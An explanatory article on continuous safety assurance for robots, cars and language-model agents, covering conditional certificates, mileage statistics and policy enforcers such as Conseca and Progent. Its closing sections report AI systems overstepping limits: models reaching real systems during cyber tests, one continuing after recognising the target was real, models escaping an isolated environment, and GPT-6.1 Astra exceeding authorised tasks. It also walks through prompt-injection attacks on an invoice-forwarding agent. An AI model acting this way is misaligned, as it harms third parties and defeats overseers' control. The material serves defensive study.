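| 1. The robot injures nobody in the corridors | claims 2 and 3 together | unsupported |
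| 2. It is at rest before anyone touches it | the braking proof, assuming that nothing approaches faster than 2 m/s | unsupported |
| 3. Walking into the robot while it stands still hurts nobody | tests of its padded edges | supported |
| 4. Only a nurse can open its drawer | tests of the lock | supported |

When the monitor measures the fast bed, the braking proof no longer applies. Claim 2 has no other support. Claim 1 needs both claim 2 and claim 3, so it loses its support as well. The other claims don't depend on bed speed. Claims 1 and 2 may still be true, but the hospital no longer has a good reason to rely on them.

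Engineers also have to decide how long claim 2 is unsupported. If one porter ran down the corridor with a bed once, the claim applies again as soon as the bed has passed. If the hospital now uses motorised bed movers every day, and they travel at 3 metres per second, the assumption is wrong for that hospital and somebody has to rewrite the argument.

Some assumptions are much harder to monitor than the speed of a bed. Campean, Kabir and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* that safety arguments also rest on assumptions about how often components fail and how efficiently human operators respond to events. The robot can't easily measure whether a nurse would reach the stop button in time, even though it can measure how its own brakes perform.

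### Certificates with conditions

A claim can still be supported after an alarm if the engineers prepared a second argument for it. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) use this idea. Schneider and Trapp developed them for systems that connect to each other in operation. A typical example is a farm baler that can control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two machines may come from different manufacturers, and there are far too many pairs for engineers to assess each one.

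A ConSert lists *guarantees*, which are safety properties of the system, and the conditions under which each one holds. A condition can be a *demand*, which another system has to meet, or *runtime evidence*, which the system collects itself. The conditions are joined by "and" and "or". Safety experts check the whole certificate before the system is sold, as they would check an ordinary one. At run time, the system only works out which guarantees hold and picks the best of them.

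*Overture*, a guide from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that develops ConSerts, explains how to derive a ConSert from an assurance case. The main claim becomes a guarantee, and each point where the argument depends on another machine ("if another system provides...") becomes a demand. Other evidence that is available only in operation becomes runtime evidence.

For the delivery robot and a motorised bed mover, the certificate might look like this:

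| Guarantee | Demand on the bed mover | Runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at 1 m/s | never exceeds 2 m/s | brakes reach 1 m/s² |
| Safe at 0.8 m/s | never exceeds 3 m/s | brakes reach 1 m/s² |
| Safe at a standstill | none | none |

The limits come from the braking formula. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot needs 4.62 metres to stop in front of a bed approaching at 3 metres per second, which is within its sensor's 5-metre range. The hospital then buys a bed mover certified to travel at no more than 2.5 metres per second. That speed is too high for the top guarantee but low enough for the next one, so the robot can drive at 0.8 metres per second without anyone having to assess the two machines together.

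Fraunhofer IESE checks these promises when machines are grouped together, and runs a separate evaluation while they work. In that evaluation, a small generated program filters the evidence by majority vote, which keeps a single bad reading from changing the result. In the institute's speed test, the program voted over three readings, so a real change takes effect only at the second reading that shows it. If the robot takes ten readings a second, that adds a tenth of a second, in which a fast bed travels another 30 centimetres. Engineers have to include this delay in the robot's reaction time, or the braking proof will be invalid.

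A certificate's conditions can also cover location. A baler that starts moving by itself is more dangerous beside a playground than in an empty field, so its certificate could allow full automation in remote fields based on weaker evidence about the tractor. The baler would then need a reliable way to determine its location.

ConSerts work only if manufacturers agree beforehand on what the promises mean. If the bed mover's "maximum speed" is an average over ten seconds, the certificates match but the robot is still unsafe. The agreement also has to cover every property that affects safety. A bed mover with a high metal frame might block the robot's view of people behind it, but the two certificates would still match if neither covers visibility.

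### Confidence as a number

A yes-or-no condition works better for a speed limit than for a neural network, whose reliability varies with light and weather. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Assured Autonomy programme for systems that contain such networks. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the programme's aim as assuring these systems continually, with formal methods at design time and monitoring in operation.

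A *dynamic assurance case* adds a calculated degree of confidence to the usual structured argument, as the DARPA-funded paper *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) explains. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself and uses learned components as sensors. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), the calculation runs during operation and gives a safety crew an up-to-date figure for how certain it is that a stated property holds.

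Suppose the property is that the aircraft's estimate of its distance from the centre line is correct to within a metre. Confidence might be 99 per cent in good light and fall to 85 per cent as the sun gets low. The crew can then slow the aircraft before anything goes wrong. A ConSert would give this warning only if somebody had made low sun one of its conditions. But the confidence figure comes from a statistical model fitted to earlier data, so it may be wrong on an unfamiliar taxiway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* lists assurance for the confidence measures as future work.

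The same paper leaves open how measurements from one mission should change the written argument before the next. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking the measurements to the argument through the risk assessment. Denney and Pai derive safety indicators from the safety case, measure them in operation and use the results to revise the estimated risk. Their example is again an aircraft that taxis autonomously.

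For example, suppose people step in front of the hospital robot 1,000 times a year, its sensor misses one in 10,000 of them, and a bumper switch that should stop the robot on light contact fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the robot hits somebody hard once in 1,000 years. After a year, the sensor's recorded miss rate is one in 2,000. The estimate becomes once in 200 years, and a claim of "less than once in 500 years" no longer holds, even though no accident has happened and no assumption monitor has raised an alarm.

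Denney and Pai also outline what it means for a set of indicators to be consistent with a safety case, as a basis for building the method into their software tool AdvoCATE. Checking for consistency could reveal that nobody measures a quantity on which the argument depends, but not that the safety case omits a hazard, because the indicators come from the safety case and have the same gaps.

### A framework for the whole life of a system

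*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (November 2025) presents a framework that adds an "evolution-time" stage to design time and run time, and uses one GSN argument for all three. Engineers label the argument's claims so that software can find them. A label can name the monitor that checks an assumption, set a minimum confidence such as 0.95, mark evidence as still missing, or give the estimated cost of producing the evidence again.

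If a monitor reports a violation, the software marks the related safety claim as reopened. Engineers later collect the reopened claims, the monitor's logs and any changes to the system, and sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They rerun a tool to renew evidence that takes little effort to produce, and manually handle claims that are critical or take a lot of effort to re-establish.

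A hospital could use all three designs, which would respond differently to a fast bed. A robot with a ConSert would slow itself to 0.8 metres per second. A dynamic assurance case would give the staff a lower confidence figure, and they would have to decide what to do about it. The November 2025 framework would put claim 2 on a list for the engineers, which would not help the person now in front of the bed but may lead to a better argument next month.

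The framework's case study is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes a warning level and stops it when radiation passes a critical level. The researchers used the model checker FDR4 to show that the controller never gets stuck and always reacts the same way to the same inputs. They used another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol or enters a forbidden zone.

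Only one part of the process is automatic. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a program called PRISM2GSN runs PRISM again, reads the results and rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. ENTRUST, described earlier, does something similar while the system is running. In the nuclear study, engineers still linked the FDR4 results and inserted the labels by hand. The monitors, the confidence scores and the analysis of changes are future work, so the study tests only the design-time stage of a framework for continuous assurance.

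Automatic rewriting prevents copying errors, but it doesn't check whether a formula matches the claim beside it. The study describes one property as meaning that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its cautious mode. Its formula, P≥1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], requires only that, with probability 1, there is some moment when radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in cautious mode. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored all later ones would satisfy it. An argument generated from this property would present a correct calculation as support for a claim it doesn't establish, and every update would repeat the mistake.

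The study's emergency stop is safe only if somebody can reach the robot, because the robot halts where the radiation is critical and waits for recovery. The safety argument should include that assumption too.

### How news from operation reaches the designers

None of these methods would reopen a claim because of the infectious spill, since no claim mentions infection. Someone on the ward has to report the spill.

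For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 gives designers a way to organise such news. It covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the design or its specification isn't adequate for the situation. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the hospital robot, the division looks like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
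|---|---|---|
| Known | a visitor walks past | a bed approaches at 3 m/s |
| Unknown | a balloon drifts along the corridor | an infectious liquid covers the floor |

Designers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. Once somebody traces the infection to the robot's wheels, the spill becomes a known hazard. After engineers teach the robot to avoid body fluids and check that it does, the spill counts as known and not hazardous. Testing before release can reveal some unknown scenarios, and under the standard manufacturers also watch for others while the vehicles are in use.

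Companies must also report some of this information to regulators. In 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and it revised the order in June 2025. Because the order covers only crashes, a company does not have to report a car that runs a red light at an empty junction, even though the car has shown the same fault as one that hits somebody there. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report other safety-relevant occurrences.

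A useful report also has to include the reason the vehicle acted as it did. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The two look the same from outside, but in an assurance case the wrong limit undermines a claim about the car's map or its reading of signs, while the deliberate speeding concerns the priority of its rules.

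### Estimating how much is still unknown

Designers can't count scenarios that nobody has seen, but they can estimate how often the next one will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once:

P(next observation is of an unseen type) ≈ *N*₁/*N*,

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen once and *N* is the number of observations. Suppose a company has sorted 1,000,000 trips by the most unusual thing that happened on each, and 40 types occur only once. The estimate is 40/1,000,000, or 0.00004, which is one trip in 25,000.

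We can see why this works by removing one trip from the records. Its type would be new to someone who had only the other 999,999 trips exactly when it is one of the 40 types that occur once. If we repeat this for every trip, 40 in a million would have a new type.

The operator of a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day should therefore expect about four trips a day of a type the fleet has never recorded. Most of these may be harmless, because the estimate covers both cells in the bottom row of the table. The estimate is also rough, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.00002 to 0.00006 if another 30 types occurred exactly twice.

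The calculation assumes that trips are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, so a company that moves its cars from a dry city to a snowy one can't reuse the old figures. It also assumes that somebody sorts the trips correctly. If the infectious spill were recorded as one more wet floor, it would add nothing to *N*₁. The estimate covers only novelty that the recorded categories distinguish. Finer categories would raise it, and a company that wanted a low figure could get one by using coarse ones.

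### What 8.8 billion miles would establish

A company might hope to skip the question of types and simply count accidents. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far cars would have to drive for that. Their benchmark is the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked separate questions, which need very different distances:

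| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence, after driving with no failures, that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show with 95% confidence that a rate 20% below the human one is lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

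The figure of 8.8 billion miles is therefore the distance needed to *measure* a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, if that rate is about the same as for human drivers. It isn't the distance needed to show that the cars are safer. Measuring a rate to within a fraction *δ* requires observing about (1.96/*δ*)² failures, which is 96 deaths for *δ* = 0.2. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would drive about 8.8 billion miles before it had killed 96 people.

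Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to drive the required miles. A fleet of 10,000 would need four years, but a company that updates its software every month would release 48 versions in that time. The miles driven by old versions count as evidence about the new one only if somebody can argue that the changes between them don't matter, and that argument belongs in the assurance case.

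The calculation also uses a Gaussian approximation, which breaks down for very safe cars. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, points out that RAND's model and two from industry, which also concluded that billions of miles were needed, all used it. Kalra and Paddock say that the approximation needs more than about 30 failures. Their simpler formula for showing an improvement, which allows only a 50 per cent chance of success, gives 5 billion miles and 43 deaths for cars 20 per cent safer than human drivers, but 31 million miles for cars 90 per cent safer. The second figure can't be right, since even cars that never kill anyone need to drive 275 million miles to show that they are no worse than human drivers.

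Another objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence a company already has. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure before any driving that their car has a tenth of the human death rate, and assume that otherwise it has twice the human rate. By Bayes' rule, 36 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95 per cent. If they started at 50 per cent, they would need 142 million miles to reach the same level. Good evidence from design and simulation can therefore replace much of the driving, but the result then depends heavily on whether the initial 90 per cent was justified.

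### A correction for stopped school buses

Violations of traffic rules are far more common than deaths, so operating records can show fairly quickly whether a correction works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of its driverless taxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. It had already installed a correction in November, but the school district of Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses afterward. In January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

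The later violations show that the update did not fully fix the problem, but it may still have made violations less frequent. Judging that requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update. Suppose the old software passed one stopped bus in 100. Even if the update changed nothing, the cars would have a 61 per cent chance of stopping correctly 50 times in a row, so a run of that length would be weak evidence of improvement. About 300 correct stops in a row would be needed for 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is below the old one.

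A recall notice records a defect and its remedy, and the regulator can check that every car has received the new software. For an assurance case, installation is weaker evidence than tests and recorded encounters with school buses. The claim that the cars stop for school buses should be reopened and stay open until tests and enough recorded encounters support it. The company would also have to say in advance what it will do in the meantime, such as keeping its cars away from bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

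Cameras on the buses recorded these violations, which could occur without a crash. A city without such cameras might have had the same problem and no record of it.

### Approving a version or a process of change

If the safety argument keeps changing, it is unclear what a regulator has approved. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations, and stress that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. They found that most existing standards cover autonomy and uncertainty only a little, if at all. The form of the argument isn't settled either. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning didn't explicitly mention assurance cases, although researchers at NASA favoured them.

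The traditional approach, which Sifakis criticized, is to approve one version of a product and require a new approval after any change. Its advantage is that the evidence applies to exactly the software in use, and after an accident everybody knows what was approved. But a known fault stays in operation while the correction waits for approval, and manufacturers have a reason to leave small faults uncorrected.

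The alternative is to approve a company's process for making changes, including its tests, monitoring and rules for withdrawing a bad update. Kalra and Paddock recommend designing regulation from the start to produce new knowledge, for example through pilot studies, and to change its safety requirements as that knowledge comes in. In *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues call assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all", and want arguments to adapt in a way that everyone affected can follow. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have jointly asked for evolving documentation of this kind.

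A regulator could approve a company's process for updating its software rather than each update, much as doctors keep their licences without being re-examined on every new treatment they learn. But a doctor changes gradually and treats one patient at a time, whereas a software update can put the same new mistake into thousands of cars overnight. A company can also follow an approved process carefully and still release a correction that doesn't work. So approving the process seems defensible only if each update goes to a few vehicles first and the regulator sees the results before the update goes to the rest of the fleet.

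Sorting changes by the claims they affect could settle much of the dispute. A ConSert is an early form of this, since experts approve every variant in advance and the system only chooses among them. A new sound for the robot's horn affects hardly any claims, so the company could install it without asking. A change to the braking assumption affects claims 1 and 2, so an independent assessor should see it first. Retraining a neural network is the difficult case because it can alter the network's response to any image. Every claim that relies on perception then becomes uncertain, however small the improvement was meant to be. If the company alone decides which changes are minor, it has a strong incentive to classify retraining as minor.

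Proposals for safety cases in AI development address this problem before release too, because a large AI model can do harm during tests or internal use, and its abilities change as training continues. Suppose a developer claims that a model can't break out of the isolated computer it is tested on, and supports the claim with an experiment on last month's version. After another month of training, the developer has a different model that the experiment didn't test. The developer would have to decide in advance when to renew the argument, for instance after a set amount of further training or before the model gets a new tool, and what has to stop if the renewal fails. Setting these rules is harder than for a robot's brakes, because no formula gives how much the model's abilities have changed since last month.

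## Situation-specific rules for language-model agents

Engineers know at design time that the delivery robot will carry medicines to wards, even though its surroundings will change. A language-model agent gets its task only at run time. In such an agent, a language model reads a request in ordinary language, calls a software tool such as "search the mailbox", reads the result and chooses its next call, until it marks the task as done. The engineers who build an email agent know which tools it has, but not whether the next user will want old emails deleted or kept.

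The general requirement that an agent do only what the user has authorised is an incomplete specification. Suppose a clerk in the hospital's purchasing department asks an agent to forward this month's invoices from a supplier, MedSupply, to the accounts office. The clerk hasn't said whether the agent may open unrelated emails to look for invoices, whether a payment reminder counts as an invoice, or what to do if a patient's name appears on an invoice. A colleague would know most of the answers and ask about the rest.

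Training a model to do the same is hard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on 28 September 2026 to drop the model's planned October release, partly because the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression and keep refining the model. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to work around a missing permission as it would any other obstacle.

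Researchers have therefore put the limits outside the model. They write a policy that specifies which tool calls the agent may make, and a separate program enforces it, much as a shield or an enforcer does for a physical system.

### Forwarding the invoices

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a design in which a language model writes a new policy for every request. The model bases the policy on the request and on *trusted context*, which is information that the developers consider safe from tampering by outsiders. In the prototype, trusted context includes the user's name, the date, the email addresses on the system and the names of files and folders. It excludes the contents of emails, because anyone can send an email with hidden instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection.

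For the clerk's request, the model might write this policy:

| Tool | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| search and read emails | the sender is billing@medsupply.example | the agent has to find the invoices |
| forward an email | the recipient is accounts@hospital.example | the clerk named the accounts office |
| any other tool | never allowed | the task doesn't need it |

Suppose someone plants a line in one of MedSupply's emails asking for copies to be sent to an outside address, and the agent treats the request as legitimate.

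| Proposed tool call | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| search for emails from billing@medsupply.example | sender matches | the tool returns three emails |
| forward the first email to copies@elsewhere.example | recipient doesn't match | the program blocks the call and gives the agent the reason |
| forward the first email to accounts@hospital.example | recipient matches | the invoice reaches the accounts office |

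The check is deterministic. It compares pieces of text without using a language model, so no instruction or argument in an email can change its result.

The program can still enforce a bad policy. Conseca's prototype uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. If a pattern only requires "accounts@hospital.example" to appear somewhere in the recipient's address, the program also accepts accounts@hospital.example.elsewhere.example, which belongs to somebody else. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for the conditions to avoid this kind of complexity.

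The policy also cannot define an invoice, so if MedSupply's second email lists patients who received its implants, the agent may forward that too. A model that could read the emails could write a stricter policy, but an instruction planted in one of them could then influence the policy as well as the agent.

### Who writes the rules, and when

Developers can also write the rules before the agent starts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. In one example, a user often sends money to a son called Bob, and the agent might confuse him with a new colleague called Bob. Any transfer of money triggers the rule, and if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the agent has to wait for the user's confirmation. Other rules can end the task, carry out a prepared action or make the language model reconsider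 its plan. People can read and audit such rules, but someone has to think of a dangerous event before they can write a rule for it.

Some tasks reveal what they need only along the way. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to send the invoices to whoever is on this week's payments rota. The agent has to read the rota before anyone can write a rule that names the recipient. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed for such cases, lets a language model propose a new policy *P′* after it has seen the result of a tool call. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then compares *P′* with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the solver tests whether

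*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, the update is a *narrowing* and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an *expansion* and needs approval. Changing "any hospital address" to "Priya's address" is a narrowing. An update that adds one outside address is an expansion, even if it removes ten other permissions. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, whatever the language model has read. In one set of tests, only 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

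This guarantee limits the agent's permissions but doesn't ensure that its actions serve the purpose of the task. A forged rota could lead to an update that restricts the permitted recipient to the wrong colleague, and Progent would accept it because the agent was already allowed to write to that person.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof about the policy itself. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, together with formal constraints on what the function may do. It asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function on examples. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

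{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>},

which means that if the precondition holds when the function *p* starts, the postcondition holds when it ends. Suppose the postcondition is that the function approves a forwarded email only if every recipient is the accounts office, but the first draft looks only at the first recipient. Tests with one recipient all pass. The proof fails because an email with a second recipient is a counterexample, and the model corrects the function.

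At run time, another language model reads the agent's planned action and fills in the function's inputs. If that model omits the second recipient, the function approves the email even though the proof is correct.

| | Who writes the rules | When the rules become fixed | What a program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | people, or a language model whose rules people can review | before the agent starts | each event against the rules |
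| Conseca | a language model | when the request arrives | each tool call against the policy |
| Progent | a language model, with optional permanent rules from people | never fully, since each tool result can lead to an update | each tool call, and whether an update adds permissions |
| VeriGuard | a language model that can consult the user | before the agent starts | a proof that the policy meets its constraints, then each action |

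### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested a simulated household robot with dangerous requests, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of everyday banking, travel and office tasks in which the user is honest but an attacker has planted instructions in the data. Miculicich and colleagues used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten fields of work and includes attacks on an agent's memory as well as planted instructions.

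| | Harmful outcomes | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0% of dangerous tasks completed; up to 79% without rules, depending on the hazard | 54% of safe tasks completed; 59% without rules |
| Conseca, 20 file and email tasks | blocked a planted request to forward emails, except where the user's task called for it | 12.0 tasks completed on average; 14.0 without a policy |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 1.0% of attacks succeeded; 39.9% without Progent | about the same as without Progent |
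| VeriGuard, ASB, agent using Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% of attacks succeeded; 49.9% without a defence | 85% of tasks completed; 89% without a defence, nearly 100% without attacks |

These results provide less evidence about the formal parts of the designs than one might expect. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0 per cent figure, which mostly reflects how well the language model GPT-4o wrote policies. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

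In the ASB test, a language model that judged each action directly, with no code and no proof, also stopped every attack, but VeriGuard blocked less of the agent's useful work. With GPT-4.1, the agent completed 57 per cent of its tasks under VeriGuard and 45 per cent under the direct judge. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate reached zero before they added the proof. A proof should matter more for rare errors, such as the overlooked second recipient, which a benchmark may not contain.

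False blocks are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on 750 programming requests. By their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules stopped 333 of these attempts for inspection. The researchers then let 58 of the 333, about one in six, through as harmless. All the requests were meant to be risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. Conseca's policy sometimes blocked a step that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to continue.

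How much useful work survives also depends on what happens after a block. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses:

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| end the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| block the action | 0% | 38% |
| block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 45% |
| explain the violation and let the agent plan again | 12% | 62% |
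| explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63% |

An explanation helps the agent to find a permitted route, but somebody still has to close the forbidden one.

Evaluating AgentSpec's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run of the agent. Conseca needs a language model to write each policy, which can take seconds. Progent and VeriGuard also call a language model while the agent works, and those calls probably take much longer than the checks, but neither paper gives timings in its main results.

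### How accurate model-written rules were

Foundation models can draft rules for agents as well as requirements for robots. Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1 writes agent rules in the AgentSpec language. They showed it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest, where they caught 87 per cent of the risky code. Some rules failed because o1 copied its examples too closely. For instance, its rules would protect the configuration files named in the examples but not other, similar files.

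Wang and colleagues' figures for the household robot are ambiguous. They report that o1's rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the risky cases, but they also give 95.56 per cent as the precision (the share of stopped actions that were risky) and 70.96 per cent as the recall (the share of risky actions that were stopped). If the recall figure is right, the rules missed almost three in ten risky actions. The rules also blocked some safe actions. When asked to prevent dangerous spills, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For cars, o1's rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

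VeriGuard's rules did better on Mind2Web-SC, a test that bars certain users from certain activities on the web. After the full process of clarification, testing and proof, the rules caught at least 99 per cent of the forbidden actions, and between 5 and 9 per cent of the actions they blocked should have been allowed. On ASB, about 10 per cent of attacks still succeeded against the first drafts of the rules alone.

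Progent's model-written policies let 3.9 per cent of attacks succeed on ASB. Shi and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust stopped all the attacks. The model lacked that information, and neither a solver nor a program verifier could have supplied it.

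The models in all these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a newer agent misled by a planted instruction would probably also be better at finding gaps in those rules.

### Permitted calls that defeat the purpose

Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to update the address book. The policy now allows it to edit contacts and to forward invoices to the contact called "Accounts office". An attacker plants a line in an email giving a new address for the accounts office.

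| Step | Tool call | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | change the address of the contact "Accounts office" | allowed |
| 2 | forward the invoices to the contact "Accounts office" | allowed |

The program has enforced the policy correctly, and the invoices have gone to the attacker.

One remedy is a rule that the agent may not send anything to a contact it has edited during the same task. The program must then keep a record of earlier calls. Developers could write this rule in AgentSpec, whose conditions can refer to the agent's previous steps. Conseca checks each call separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian leave rules about sequences to future work, giving the example that sending one email is harmless but flooding an inbox is not. It is hard to think of the dangerous sequences beforehand, and an attacker has a strong incentive to find one that the developers missed. *Extending the Formalism and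 Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this weakness in Conseca, where an agent under an attacker's influence could model how the policies are produced and propose a series of harmless-looking actions that together do damage.

Other attacks need only a single permitted call. If a user asks for a hotel in Paris, planted text might persuade the agent to book the attacker's hotel instead of a better one, and the user has authorised it to book a hotel. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't prevent such attacks, and they removed two of them from AgentDojo before testing. They argue that an attacker who controls the information about hotels could simply falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell the difference. That may be a fair reason to exclude these attacks, but the 1.0 per cent figure doesn't cover them.

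The agent can also fail the clerk even when there is no attacker. If it forwards two of the three invoices and reports that it is done, it has complied with every rule, because permissions don't require it to do anything. A completeness check would have to count the invoices, which again requires somebody to define what an invoice is.

### A test environment that was not closed

Rules for a situation also depend on what their author believes about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where that belief was false. Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computer systems by giving them exercises in simulated networks. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The instructions had told the models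 that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environments.

The exercises were harmless only if no connection led outside. A monitor could easily have checked this, since a single connection to an outside address would have violated the assumption. The earliest incidents date from April, but neither company noticed them at the time. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six in which a model had broken into real systems. It lists real-time monitoring and a careful check of all internet access before the tests among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

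The instructions made matters worse by presenting the assumption to the models as fact. It was as if engineers had programmed the delivery robot to treat any measured speed above 2 metres per second as a sensor error. One model correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An older model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while the newest one stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. It concludes that a model's understanding of its situation can determine whether an action is aligned or harmful.

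A fixed list of permitted addresses would have blocked the connections regardless of what the models believed. A policy derived from trusted context might not have, because the false statement came from the developers, and a language model writing rules for a network it was told was closed would have little reason to forbid outside addresses. The instructions also did not limit where the models could search. Anthropic thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

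An agent can also make such an assumption false by its own actions. Just over a week before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had reported that its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw (Nolan, 2026). Checking for open connections beforehand would not have been enough, because the models created the way out during the test.

Monitoring during the test helps only if the alarm leads to action. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 900 calls between the alarm and the shutdown. If the alarm had automatically cut the agent's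 network connection, as a Simplex module switches to its backup controller, stopping the agent would not have depended on a person.
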